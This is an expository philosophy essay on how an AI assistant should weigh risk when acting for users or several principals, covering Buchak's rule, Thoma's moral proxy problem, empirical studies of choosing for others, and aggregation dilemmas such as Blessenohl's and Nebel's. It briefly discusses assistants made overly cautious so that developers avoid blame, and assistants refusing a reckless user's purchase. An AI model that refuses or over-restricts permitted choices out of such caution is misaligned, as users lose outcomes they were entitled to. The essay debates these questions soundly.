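One argument for deferring to Ana's attitude to risk is that it partly determines which gambles are good for her. On this view, the certain loss of 2 years is in her interest if she is cautious but not if she is risk-neutral. Another argument, based on autonomy, is that the choice of treatment is hers, so an assistant that ignored her caution would be paternalistic. This second argument is strongest when the assistant makes a choice that Ana would normally make herself, especially if she has given it instructions. It is weaker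 for decisions that were never hers, such as which treatments a health service should fund. Economists often compare treatments for that purpose by the average number of healthy years they save, which is a risk-neutral method regardless of the patients' attitudes.

Bovens defends the permissive answer on the grounds that someone who chooses for Ana may feel unable to risk being responsible for a disaster. Thoma notes that the point can't simply be to spare the decision-maker distress, because the choice would then no longer be purely on Ana's behalf. Bovens must mean that the decision-maker is entitled to choose the attitude to risk, but then it is unclear why they may be more cautious than Ana but not bolder. The argument also fits software less well, since the people who would feel responsible are developers who may never learn what happened to her.

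### When nobody knows the principal's attitude

Buchak's own rule, from *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2017), is to follow a person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise to use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues retell her example of a driver who finds that the rear seatbelts in a shared car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to have the belts repaired and arrive late, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to take the risk.

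Buchak holds that people could reasonably fault a choice for being too bold but not, within limits, for being too cautious. Thoma replies that Buchak's 2017 paper doesn't explain this asymmetry, and Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that it exists. A client whose financial adviser is too cautious loses a chance of future income, which may matter as much as the savings the adviser protected.

Whether it is worse for an assistant to be too cautious for its user or not cautious enough depends on the options. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether its user is risk-neutral or cautious, with r(p) = p², and can take either a sure amount or an even chance of 10 units of well-being. The gamble is worth 5 to a risk-neutral user and 2.5 to a cautious one. If the sure amount is 4.5, a risk-neutral user loses only 0.5 by their own valuation when the assistant takes it, while a cautious user loses 2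 when the assistant gambles. If the sure amount is 3, the risk-neutral user loses 2 when the assistant takes it, and the cautious user loses 0.5 when it gambles. If r(p) = p² is the most cautious reasonable attitude, an assistant following Buchak's rule takes the sure amount in both cases.

Buchak later suggested as a justification that choosing for Ana under risk resembles dividing goods among her possible future selves, and that caution favours the self who would be worst off. Thoma objects that this reasoning, if sound, should also apply when we know that Ana isn't cautious, so it would undermine the first half of Buchak's rule. In a talk in July, Buchak (2026) used the link between risk and distribution to set out a general form of principle for both known and unknown attitudes.

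Other critics disagree about how much risk to take on behalf of people in need. Lisa Hecht argues that we may gamble on someone's behalf if the gamble gives them a chance of a minimally decent life. Julian Jonker thinks that people's vulnerability gives us especially strong reasons to be cautious. The default can also matter when the stakes are very large. Some have used it to argue that preventing human extinction is less desirable than it seems, because humanity's survival carries great risks of its own. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that nobody has yet found a way to combine people's interests that respects their attitudes to risk and also works when a choice affects how many people will exist.

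### Is caution a value or a strategy?

Suppose Ana is cautious, but the assistant gives her the second treatment, and she is lucky and loses no years. Buchak thinks attitudes to risk are only strategies for getting what one wants. If that is true of Ana's caution, the assistant has served her as well as it could. But some theorists think that people value chances in themselves, or dislike risk in itself. If Ana does, the assistant deprived her of something she valued, even though the treatment went well.

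If Ana values safety for its own sake, every reason to defer to her view of the outcomes is also a reason to defer to her caution. If her caution is only a strategy, the argument from her interests fails, because an assistant with a different reasonable strategy is still pursuing what she wants. Jacob Nebel and Buchak hold, in unpublished work, that when reasonable attitudes to risk rank two gambles differently, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for a person, whatever their own attitude.

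The argument from autonomy might still hold, but not every habit deserves deference. Thoma imagines a shopper who always picks the left of two identical heads of lettuce. Someone who buys lettuce for this shopper and picks the one on the right shows no disrespect. Ana's caution may matter more than the shopper's habit, since it could be part of her character or a resolution she has made. Even so, she might be glad to have someone bolder act for her.

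In practice, the two kinds of caution are hard to tell apart. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two travellers, Pat and Matt, who equally dislike sitting in airports and missing flights. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour early. This looks like a difference in strategy, but Pat also seems to mind the wait less because it is safer. An assistant could avoid having to distinguish the two by asking Ana how much risk she wants it to take for her, as well as how much she would take herself. If her answers differ, what she wants the assistant to do is the better guide, because it respects her wishes whichever theory of caution is correct.

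### One choice or thousands

So far the assistant has acted for Ana. But the same software may make similar choices for thousands of people, and its designer decides how it will handle all of them. An artificial agent may act for each user, or for a designer or regulator who oversees many decisions at once. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem.

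In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many of us would choose the first, and this seems neither irrational nor immoral. If a designer must set one policy for 100 such choices with independent outcomes, always taking the risky option saves 150 people on average, compared with 100 for the safe one. The chance that the risky policy saves fewer than 100 is only about 0.04%.

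The same happens with very small risks. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying every time would kill about 300 people and changing every time would kill about 200. The chance that staying kills fewer than 250 is roughly 0.1%, and the chance that changing kills more than 250 is about 0.7%. Thoma concludes that a designer who controls enough of these choices should make the software risk-neutral in each one.

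The number of choices needed depends on how much better the risky option is on average. If the rescue team has only a 34% chance of saving three people, the risky policy saves 102 people on average over 100 choices, but does worse than the safe policy about 46% of the time. The designer would need about 27,000 choices to be 99% sure of saving more people by taking the risk.

The outcomes also have to be independent. If all 100 rescue decisions rely on the same faulty estimate, they may succeed or fail together, and the designer then faces a single gamble between 300 lives and none. In that case, caution makes as much sense as it did in the original choice. This is a serious limitation for assistants, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that automated systems that act quickly, in large numbers and in similar ways have already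 had unpredictable effects on markets.

The designer's view leaves out each patient's attitude to the risk to her own life, as Ana's choice of treatment shows. Suppose 10,000 patients as cautious as Ana face her choice. They would lose 20,000 years of life in total with the first treatment and about 18,000 with the second, with only about a 0.01% chance of losing more than 20,000. Even a designer who applied Ana's cautious attitude to the total would choose the second. But about 1,000 patients would then lose 18 years each, and every one of the 10,000 would have preferred the first treatment. The total is lower because the patients who lose nothing outweigh those who lose 18 years, but a patient has only one life and can't offset her own loss with other patients' better outcomes.

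A single user can sometimes take the wider view too. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100 of them, which bring in $12,500 on average and lose money only about 7% of the time. If an assistant makes hundreds of small, independent purchases for Ana, being cautious about each one will probably leave her worse off by her own standards. That reasoning doesn't apply to rare, high-stakes choices, like her treatment.

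Thoma doesn't think either perspective is right for every artificial agent. People reasonably disagree about risk, which is a reason to give each user a personal risk setting. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only as part of a large total. Yet designers decide thousands of cases at once, and they would have to ignore results they can foresee in order to imitate cautious users. But designing for the total gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. The standard textbook approach, which builds an agent to maximise the expected value of its objective, already favours the designer's perspective, usually without argument.

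### Proxies, tools and reckless users

One way to decide is to use Clatterbuck and colleagues' distinction between proxies and off-the-shelf tools. A proxy speaks and acts in its user's name, as a lawyer or personal assistant does, so it should be as cautious or bold as the user. If it sends emails and arranges meetings with a very different attitude to risk, it misrepresents the user. A tool only has to deliver good results, so its developers can choose its attitude to risk, provided they tell users how it performs.

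Their model for a tool is the menu of funds in a retirement plan. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. But the aggressive portfolio would at one point have lost 44% of its value, compared with 14% for the conservative one. Savers can choose between the portfolios without understanding every investment. The menu also limits savers' choices, since no option holds only shares.

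Many designs fall between fully copying the user's attitude to risk and giving everyone the same fixed one. Developers can copy the user's attitude within limits, start from a default that adapts only partly to the user, or use an attitude typical of the user's demographic group. They can also let users choose from a menu of attitudes, or make the assistant more cautious when more is at stake. So a shared assistant might be a proxy when it writes to Ben's clients and a tool when it backs up the company's files.

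Limits matter most for reckless users. The case for them is strongest when other people bear the risk. For example, no developer should build a car that drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its owner likes to. A limit is more paternalistic when the risk falls mainly on the user, as it does if they want to put all their savings into lottery tickets. Human advisers can't stop a client from buying risky assets, but they don't have to help. An assistant could take the same middle course by refusing to make the purchase and leaving the user free to make it elsewhere.

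Limiting the user's attitude to risk isn't always enough to protect other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is so cautious about being late that the car speeds, endangering everyone else on the road. Developers therefore also need to limit the risks that the assistant imposes on others, whatever the user's attitude to risk.

Developers have their own reasons to be cautious, because a large, visible loss can damage their reputation or lead to a lawsuit, while few users will notice a gain they missed. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that developers' attitudes deserve some weight, since developers share responsibility for what their systems do. But a developer that makes an assistant overly cautious mainly to avoid blame is putting its own interests ahead of the user's.

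### What people do when they choose for others

Psychologists have compared the risks people take for themselves with those they take for others. They usually report the difference as d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much choices vary. When d is 0.15, the two groups of choices overlap almost completely. If we pick one choice at random from each group, the one from the more cautious group will be the more cautious of the two about 54% of the time.

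Pavel Atanasov pooled 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants and found that people were slightly more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves (d = 0.15; abstract in Marginal Revolution, *We are more risk-averse for other people*, 2021). The difference rose to 0.33 when losses were possible and disappeared when people could only gain. Atanasov suggests that people choosing for others try to avoid blame for losses more than they seek credit for gains, an incentive that developers also face.

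*Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) found a small average difference in the opposite direction, with people taking slightly more risk for others (d = 0.10). But in hypothetical cases with high stakes, people were much more cautious for others (d between −0.66 and −0.78). *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) found no overall difference across 49 studies with 7,576 participants, but people were more cautious for others in medical decisions and took more risk for them in social ones, such as whether to ask someone out.

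Professionals may behave differently from the students and other lay people in most of these studies. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) ran four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers and hospital leaders. Participants chose between safe and risky options in realistic but hypothetical cases, for themselves or for a client or colleague. Choices for others did not differ consistently from choices for oneself, even though the sample was large enough to detect the strong effects that Polman and Wu reported for similar cases.

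These averages don't show whether people defer, because a cautious person who defers to a bold friend and a bold person who defers to a cautious one would cancel out. More direct evidence suggests that many people don't defer. Polman and Wu found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little relation to the choices they made for them. Ballyk (2025), in *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk*, studied choices that affected both the decision-maker and a recipient. Over a third of decision-makers were willing to accommodate the recipient's attitude to risk, but they tended to favour attitudes close to their own.

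Thoma observes that unless the permissive answer is right, people regularly fail in their duty when they choose for others. This is weak support for the permissive answer, since people may fail in this duty as they do in others, or may not know what the other person wants. The observation also matters to designers, because an assistant trained to imitate how people choose for others would probably not learn to defer.

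### When the principals have different attitudes

With several principals, the assistant can still defer to each of them in decisions that affect only that person. For example, it can put Ana's pension into shares and Ben's into bonds. Joint decisions are harder. Suppose both founders think there is a 0.7 probability that the industry will adopt E. The company can either build a product that gives each founder 10 units of well-being if the industry adopts E and nothing otherwise, or choose a sure payment to each. Ana is risk-neutral, so she values the product at 7. Ben is cautious, with r(p) = p², so he values it at 4.9.

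If the assistant must be risk neutral, it builds the product whenever the sure payment is below 7 for each founder. Clatterbuck and colleagues read Buchak as holding that a choice for a group should follow its most cautious reasonable member, in which case the assistant would build only if the payment is below 4.9. Tobey Scharding has proposed using the average attitude in the population. Averaging the founders' attitudes gives a limit of 5.95, as does adding up their own valuations with equal weights. On the permissive answer, a designer may use any of these rules, and the choice affects whether the assistant builds the product for any payment between 4.9 and 7.

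Following the most cautious member protects people from risks they would refuse, but it also gives that member control. If a third founder joined with r(p) = p³, the limit would fall to 3.43, no matter how many bolder founders there were. A founder could also gain influence by pretending to be more cautious, just as Dana could by pretending to be pessimistic.

Requiring risk neutrality looks worst when the founders agree. Suppose Ana is as cautious as Ben and the sure payment is 5.5 each. Both would take it, but a risk-neutral assistant would build the product. Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity can't justify overruling them, because they have the same beliefs, want the same outcomes and are equally cautious. Overruling them would require a reason to disregard their caution, such as a long series of similar, independent decisions. Deference is therefore more attractive here than when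 the founders' beliefs conflicted. But when their attitudes to risk differ, following them can commit the assistant to an option that is certain to leave the founders with less in total.

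## Can different risk attitudes be respected without a certain loss?

Suppose the outcome of the company's next decision depends on a fair coin toss, and both founders know the coin is fair. Ana is cautious, with r(p) = p², and Ben is risk-neutral. The amounts are units of well-being, and a unit counts equally whoever gets it.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Ana 4, Ben 10 | Ana 4, Ben 0 |
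| Y | Ana 10, Ben 4.5 | Ana 0, Ben 4.5 |

Option X gives Ana a sure 4 and Ben a gamble with a 0.5 chance of 10. Option Y gives Ana the gamble and Ben a sure 4.5. Ana values the gamble at 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 and Ben values it at 5, so both prefer X.

But if it doesn't matter who gets what, Y turns out better whichever way the coin lands. On heads, Y gives the founders 10 and 4.5, while X gives them 10 and 4. On tails, Y gives them 4.5 and 0, while X gives them 4 and 0. An assistant that follows the founders' shared preference therefore gives up half a unit of their combined well-being for certain.

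### Blessenohl's dilemma

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued in 2020 that anyone who chooses for people with different attitudes to risk must sometimes pick either an option that everyone likes less than another, or one that is sure to turn out worse than another (summarised in Cibinel 2022, *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*). The ex ante Pareto principle rules out the first choice, and statewise dominance rules out the second. Blessenohl argues that if reasonable people may differ in their attitudes to risk, these two principles cannot both hold alongside anonymity, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who gets which amount of well-being.

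We can build such a case from any difference in attitude to risk. Take a gamble and a sure amount that the founders rank differently, which here means any sure amount between 2.5 and 5. Both founders want Ana to have the sure amount and Ben to have the gamble. Swapping the two would leave the same pair of amounts in every state, so the two arrangements are equally good by anonymity and dominance. Adding a small bonus to the swapped arrangement makes it strictly better in every state, but both founders still prefer the original. In the table, the sure amount is 4 and the bonus is Ben's extra half unit.

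The more the founders' attitudes to risk differ, the larger the certain loss can be. With sure bonuses for both founders, the certain loss can come close to 2.5 units, the gap between Ana's and Ben's values for the gamble. If Ana valued the gamble at 4.9, sure bonuses could produce a certain loss of less than 0.1.

No founder is certain to lose. On heads, Ana would have done better under Y, and on tails Ben would have. The loss is certain only from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't care which founder gets the larger share.

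### Why different beliefs are not to blame

When Ana and Ben agreed to wait, each expected 8 units from a total that could only be 10, so they could not both be right. Under X, they expect 4 and 5 units on average, and both figures are correct. Each can see that X suits the other, since Ana gets a sure amount and Ben gets a gamble. They could share all their evidence and still want X. Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity does not apply, because neither founder's reason for choosing X casts doubt on the other's.

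Nissan-Rozen (2020), in *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty*, draws the same contrast with the conflict over different probabilities, which the philosopher John Broome discussed in 1987. Broome proposed using the same probabilities for everyone when judging how good an option is for each person. That cannot help with X and Y, where everyone already uses the same probabilities.

According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), the ex ante and ex post approaches are compatible when the odds are known. But their result depends on Harsanyi's assumption of expected utility and on scoring outcomes by the same utilities that represent people's choices under risk. X and Y instead measure well-being separately from those utilities. The conflict can also arise without Buchak's rule. If Ana maximised expected utility and her utility were the square root of her well-being, she would still value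 the gamble at 2.5.

An assistant could easily mistake a difference in risk attitudes for a difference in beliefs. If it assumed that both founders were risk-neutral, it would infer from their choice of X that Ana puts the probability of heads below 0.4 and Ben puts it above 0.45. It would then dismiss their agreement as a bet between people with different beliefs. Asking each founder how likely heads is would correct the mistake.

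### How little the conflict requires

A founder might object that Y looks better only because the assistant ignores who gets what. Nissan-Rozen replaces anonymity with the Common Principle, under which an option is better if it produces a larger total, more equally shared, in every state. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the founders get 1.9 units each or 4.9 units each. The alternative gives Ana 2.7 either way, and gives Ben 0 when the equal shares would be 1.9 and 7 when they would be 4.9. Both founders prefer the alternative. Ben values it at 3.5 and the equal shares at 3.4, while Ana values it at 2.7 and the equal shares at 2.65. But the Common Principle favors the equal shares, because their total is larger in both states (3.8 against 2.7, and 9.8 against 9.7) and is divided evenly.

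These margins are small, but Nissan-Rozen shows that a similar case exists whenever one person is risk-neutral and the other gives two equally likely states different weights. The conflict therefore remains even if we limit how cautious people may reasonably be, unless the limit allows only risk neutrality.

Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, keeps anonymity and dominance but weakens the requirement to respect unanimity. An observer has to follow everyone's interests only when inequality is not at stake, meaning that in every state the two options either contain the same amounts in a different order or give everyone equal shares. These conditions still imply that any given prospect must be equally good for everybody. If a sure 4 were better than the gamble for Ana and worse for Ben, swapping their places would produce the contradiction again.

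Bradley's conditions also rule out caution about unknown odds, even when everyone is equally cautious. Suppose Jocelyn wins a prize if a ball drawn from an urn is black, and Kit wins it if the ball is white. One urn holds five balls of each colour, and another holds ten black and white balls in an unknown mixture. Daniel Ellsberg suggested in 1961 that many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, and many experiments have since confirmed this. If Jocelyn and Kit both prefer that urn, respecting their unanimous preference means choosing it. But either urn produces exactly one winner, so an impartial observer has no reason to care which one they use.

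*A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) finds a conflict just by comparing how well off people are, without adding up their well-being or sharing anything out. It assumes that attitudes to risk are irrelevant to this comparison when nothing is uncertain, so Ana and Ben are equally well off if both have 10 units, both have 4 or both have 0. Since they would be equally well off whether the gamble yields 10 or 0, dominance implies that Ana with the gamble is as well off as Ben with the gamble. But Ana is better off with a sure 4 than with the gamble, and Ben is better off with the gamble than with a sure 4. Ana with a sure 4 is therefore better off than Ben with a sure 4, which contradicts the assumption that they are equally well off.

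A related difficulty arises if we want a group to reflect its members' caution. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, required a group to follow unanimous preferences and to become more cautious whenever all its members do. If the group and its members all maximise expected utility, the group must then copy one member's preferences. Which member it copies may depend on how people rank sure outcomes, but not on their attitudes to risk.

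A choice about money shows why. Suppose the group can either give Ana a sure $100 and Ben nothing, or toss a coin to decide whether they get $49 each or $36 each. If both founders are risk-neutral and have equal weights, the sure option scores 100 and the toss averages 85, so the group refuses the toss. If both have square-root utility, the sure option scores 10 and the toss averages 13, so the group accepts it. Making both founders more cautious therefore leads the group to take a gamble it would otherwise refuse. This happens because, under Harsanyi's sum, the founders' caution also makes the group averse to inequality, and here that aversion outweighs its aversion to risk. Hayashi concludes that the ex ante Pareto principle may be questionable even when everyone's beliefs agree.

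### Caution about each person or about the total?

An assistant can take caution into account in two ways. It can value each founder's prospects using that founder's own attitude to risk, then add the results. X then scores 4 + 5 = 9 and Y scores 2.5 + 4.5 = 7. Or it can add up the founders' well-being in each state and apply a single attitude to the totals. Depending on the state, X then totals 14 or 4 and Y totals 14.5 or 4.5, so Y ranks higher whatever that attitude is.

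Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes to risk supports the version that starts from each person's own prospects. We have reason to be cautious on Ana's behalf because she might bear a loss she would not have risked. A steady total does not protect her from that loss if her own share could be either 10 or 0.

The two methods can disagree even when everyone is equally cautious. Mogensen divides the gambles from Allais's puzzle between Afryea and Beom-seok, who are equally cautious and value money in the same way. A draw from 100 tickets determines what they receive.

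| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |
| Q | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |

Suppose $1 million is worth 100 units of well-being, $5 million is worth 200, and both people have r(p) = p². Afryea values P at 100 and Q at about 99. Beom-seok values P at 2 and Q at about 1.2. Both prefer P, but on any given ticket P and Q give out the same pair of prizes, so total well-being is the same under both options.

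Nissan-Rozen reports that the clash between unanimity and larger, more equal totals disappears under Buchak's rule if everyone shares the same cautious r. That is true when the better option gives everyone equal amounts, because equally cautious people who pool their gambles and share the result equally cannot all end up with worse prospects. But the clash can return when the better option gives people unequal amounts. If Q also gave half a unit to whoever was worse off on each ticket, its total would be larger than P's and more equally shared on every ticket. Afryea would value Q at about 99 and Beom-seok at about 1.7, so both would still prefer P.

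Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) proves that similar cases arise under any decision theory that breaks the sure-thing principle. It mainly criticizes Buchak's view of how to distribute well-being, which gives more weight to people who are worse off. Suppose there are two people, and the worse-off person gets a weight of three-quarters and the better-off person a quarter. Cat and Dan each apply these weights to their own worse and better results in two equally likely states.

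| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Value to Cat | Value to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 | 38 | 26 |
| L | Cat 32, Dan 28 | Cat 60, Dan 32 | 39 | 29 |
| M | Cat 24, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 32 | 32 | 32 |

If the assistant scores each outcome for the group and then applies caution, K gets 32 in both states. L gets 29 in one state and 39 in the other, which comes to 31.5 after applying caution, so the assistant chooses K although Cat and Dan both prefer L. According to Nebel, this happens because the method avoids a risk to the group that no individual faces.

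If the assistant instead starts from each person's own values and then gives priority to the lower one, M scores 32 and L scores 31.5. But L has the better outcome in both states. In state 1, L gives the pair 32 and 28, while M gives them 32 and 24. In state 2, Cat gets more under L and Dan gets the same. Nebel imagines that the true state is written on the underside of a napkin. If the assistant looked, it would choose L whichever state it found, so an assistant that prefers M has to refuse to look, even if looking takes no time or effort.

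The assistant can violate both principles if it chooses as if it had an equal chance of being Cat or Dan. This is the veil of ignorance, on which Buchak's own argument relies. The assistant then faces four equally likely possibilities, Cat or Dan in either state, and gives more weight to the worse ones. Suppose a new option gives one person 52 and the other 24, with who gets which depending on the state. It scores 31, while K and M each score 30, so the assistant chooses it. Yet K has the better distribution in both states by Buchak's weights, 32 to 31, and both Cat and Dan prefer M, also by 32 to 31.

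### Is well-being all that matters in an outcome?

Cibinel instead doubts welfarism, the assumption that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off people are in it. In an example from the paper on welfare and autonomy, two people are moderately ill. One medicine would fully cure one of them, chosen by a fair coin, so the outcome would be (10, 0) or (0, 10). Another would partly cure both, giving (5, 5).

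If both patients like risk, with r(p) = √p, each values the first medicine at about 7.1 and both prefer it to the partial cure. If both are cautious, with r(p) = p², each values it at 2.5 and both prefer the partial cure. By the ex ante Pareto principle, the better medicine therefore depends on the patients' attitudes. A medicine can't be better overall unless at least one of its possible outcomes is better, and (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good if the patients have the same attitude. So (10, 0) must be better than (5, 5) for patients who like risk and worse for cautious ones, although each outcome gives them the same well-being whichever attitude they have.

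Cibinel's first theorem generalises the example. If both cautious and bold attitudes to risk are reasonable, no ranking can satisfy all of welfarism, the ex ante Pareto principle, dominance and equal treatment of people with the same attitude to risk. The Pareto principle here covers only people who have the same evidence and know what is good for them, but they don't have to maximise expected utility.

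A welfarist could reply that the patients' well-being differs, because a person's attitude to risk partly determines how well off they are. Cibinel asks us to imagine caring only about the welfare of one person, who we know is in pain. We should hope to learn that the pain is mild, whatever the person's attitude to risk. But the welfarist's reply implies that we should sometimes be indifferent between learning that the person is cautious and in less pain and learning that they like risk and are in more pain. Someone who likes risk might endure pain better, but then they would feel less of it.

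The second theorem shows what we lose by giving up welfarism. If we keep dominance and the ex ante Pareto principle, we can't hold both that outcomes with the same well-being for each person are equally good and that swapping two people's sure amounts never matters, whatever their attitudes to risk.

Risk-prioritarianism interprets Harsanyi's sum so that people's attitudes to risk set the priority of their gains. It drops the claim about swaps and can justify X. We can model Ana's caution with the utility √(10x), where x is her well-being, so that her scale matches Ben's at 0 and 10. X then scores about 16.3 on heads and 6.3 on tails, while Y scores about 14.5 and 4.5. X now has the better outcome in both states, so the founders' agreement no longer conflicts with dominance.

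As in the division of the $100, the drawback is that attitudes to risk matter even when nothing is uncertain. Ana's 4 units now count for more than Ben's 6. Blessenohl objected on similar grounds to a related theory built on Buchak's rule. Risk-prioritarianism also relies on expected utility, so it doesn't help with Afryea and Beom-seok. They have the same attitude to risk, so the theory gives no reason to favour one over the other.

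The Unanimity Rule, as Cibinel calls it, instead drops the claim that outcomes with the same well-being are equally good. It ranks one option at least as high as another only if everybody does, and judges an outcome by the option that led to it. Suppose Ana and Ben are both risk-neutral and prefer a 90% chance of 10 units each to a sure 5 each. If they take the chance and both get nothing, the rule still counts this outcome as better than 5 units each. Cibinel leaves open whether a better theory of this kind exists, but rejects this one because it gives no weight to how well off people end up.

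### Which principle should the assistant give up?

If the assistant gives up the ex ante Pareto principle, it chooses Y. Both founders can then object that it gave Ana a gamble she did not want and took away one that Ben wanted, although both understood the odds perfectly. The assistant can point to the extra half unit that Y yields either way, but Ben loses 5.5 on heads and Ana loses 4 on tails. Nissan-Rozen connects giving up the principle with the question of whether a group has interests beyond those of its members. If it has none, it is hard to say for whose sake the assistant overruled the founders.

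Repetition can change the founders' preferences. Suppose the assistant is setting a policy for 100 independent decisions like this one, and each founder judges the series as a whole. Choosing X every time gives Ana a sure 400. Choosing Y every time gives her 500 on average, and even with r(p) = p² she values that series at about 472. She now prefers Y, while Ben still prefers X by 500 to 450. Because they disagree, the assistant can weigh Ana's gain against Ben's loss without overruling a shared preference.

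Giving up dominance allows the assistant to choose X, but it then has to commit to X before the toss. If it can still change its mind afterwards and judges outcomes by their total, it will switch to Y whichever side comes up. Ana will want it to switch on heads, and Ben will want it to switch on tails. Mogensen adds that someone who follows people's risk-weighted prospects in such cases must care about something other than how good the outcomes are, which is incompatible with consequentialism. A designer who believes that people have a right to decide which risks they bear may find this easy to accept.

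Fleurbaey and Zuber show how the assistant could compare people's situations without dominance. It replaces each person's gamble with the sure amount that person finds equally good, then compares the sure amounts. This ranking can reverse once the outcome is known. Suppose a coin toss gives Ana 12 and Ben 10 on heads, and Ana 1 and Ben 0 on tails. If Ana finds her gamble as good as a sure 3.75 and Ben finds his as good as a sure 5, the assistant treats Ana as worse off before the toss, even though she will be better off than Ben however the coin lands. An assistant that wanted to help the worse-off founder would promise its help to Ana before the toss, then prefer to have promised it to Ben.

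The assistant could also judge everybody's prospects by one attitude to risk. That works if the attitude fits expected utility, as risk neutrality does, but the cases of Afryea and Cat show that it fails for a shared r(p) = p². Bradley notes that defenders of expected utility can still allow for some caution by treating features such as the chance a person had as part of the outcome. Yet if Ana is more cautious than Ben, a common attitude overrides the attitude of at least one of them, and whether the assistant may do this depends on how much deference it owes a single person.

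In a 2022 article, Cibinel proposes weighing the complaints each person could make against a choice, taking their attitudes to risk into account. If the assistant chooses X and the coin lands tails, Ben gets nothing when he could have had 4.5. But he wanted the gamble and understood it, so his complaint seems weaker than Ana's would be if the assistant had chosen Y and left her with nothing. This explains why X could be the right choice even though an impartial observer would prefer Y's outcomes. In the later paper, Cibinel acknowledges that the proposal needs additions to be a complete theory. A designer would also have to decide how much accepting a risk weakens a person's complaint.

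The founders can avoid this choice if the assistant can pick Y and then swap their shares, so that Ana gets a sure 4.5 and Ben gets the gamble. Ana prefers this to X, Ben finds it equally good, and the total is still half a unit larger than under X. The same method works whenever one option contains larger amounts than another in every state, because the assistant can rearrange them so that nobody gets less than under the other option. It requires benefits that people can pass to each other, such as the founders' money. The two patients can't exchange a cure once the medicine has worked on one of them.

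## What does fairness require before and after the outcome is known?

When a benefit can't be divided or passed on, an assistant has to decide who gets it. Suppose the company can spare one founder for a long holiday, and Ana and Ben have equal claims to it. The holiday is worth 10 units of well-being to whoever goes. The assistant can give it to Ana or toss a fair coin. Either way, one founder gets 10 units and the other gets 0, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights ranks the two methods equally. Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

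Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe two patients who need the same donated kidney equally and have waited equally long. Many people think a lottery should decide. But if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, the lottery's outcome is as good in every state as the outcome of picking one of them. A natural extension of statewise dominance then implies that the two methods are equally good. Anyone who agrees with Diamond that the lottery is better has to reject that principle or describe the outcomes differently.

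Drawing lots has long been considered fair. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, quote the judge at his trial, who held that the crew should have drawn lots. The judge's reasons included that lots put people with equal rights on an equal footing and that they guard against partiality. The second reason matters less if everyone already trusts the assistant to be impartial.

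### Harsanyi's and Broome's replies

Harsanyi denied that lotteries make a choice fairer. He added that even if chance mattered, accidents of birth already provide plenty of it. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If it were, a government might have reason to reshuffle people's genes at random, which hardly anyone would support. Epstein and Segal answer that chance has already determined people's genes, so a second lottery would add nothing.

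Broome proposed putting fairness into the description of the outcomes. Missing the holiday after losing a fair toss is then a better outcome for Ben than missing it because the assistant picked Ana. The toss has a better outcome than picking Ana whether the coin lands heads or tails, so dominance favours it. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply, but point out that anyone who uses it must still say how to redescribe the outcomes and show that doing so creates no contradictions.

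Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that a utilitarian approach can't adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice. On his account, fairness means treating equal claims equally, so it would be perfectly fair if neither founder went on holiday, as a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly* makes clear. The reason to send one of them is that someone benefits, and a lottery gives the loser's claim what Broome calls surrogate satisfaction. He thinks this surrogate satisfaction can sometimes outweigh a fairer outcome. Lazenby (2014) disagrees, and thinks equal chances should count only when the options have equally fair outcomes. If Lazenby is right, the toss is fairer than simply choosing Ana, but equal chances could never make waiting fairer than splitting.

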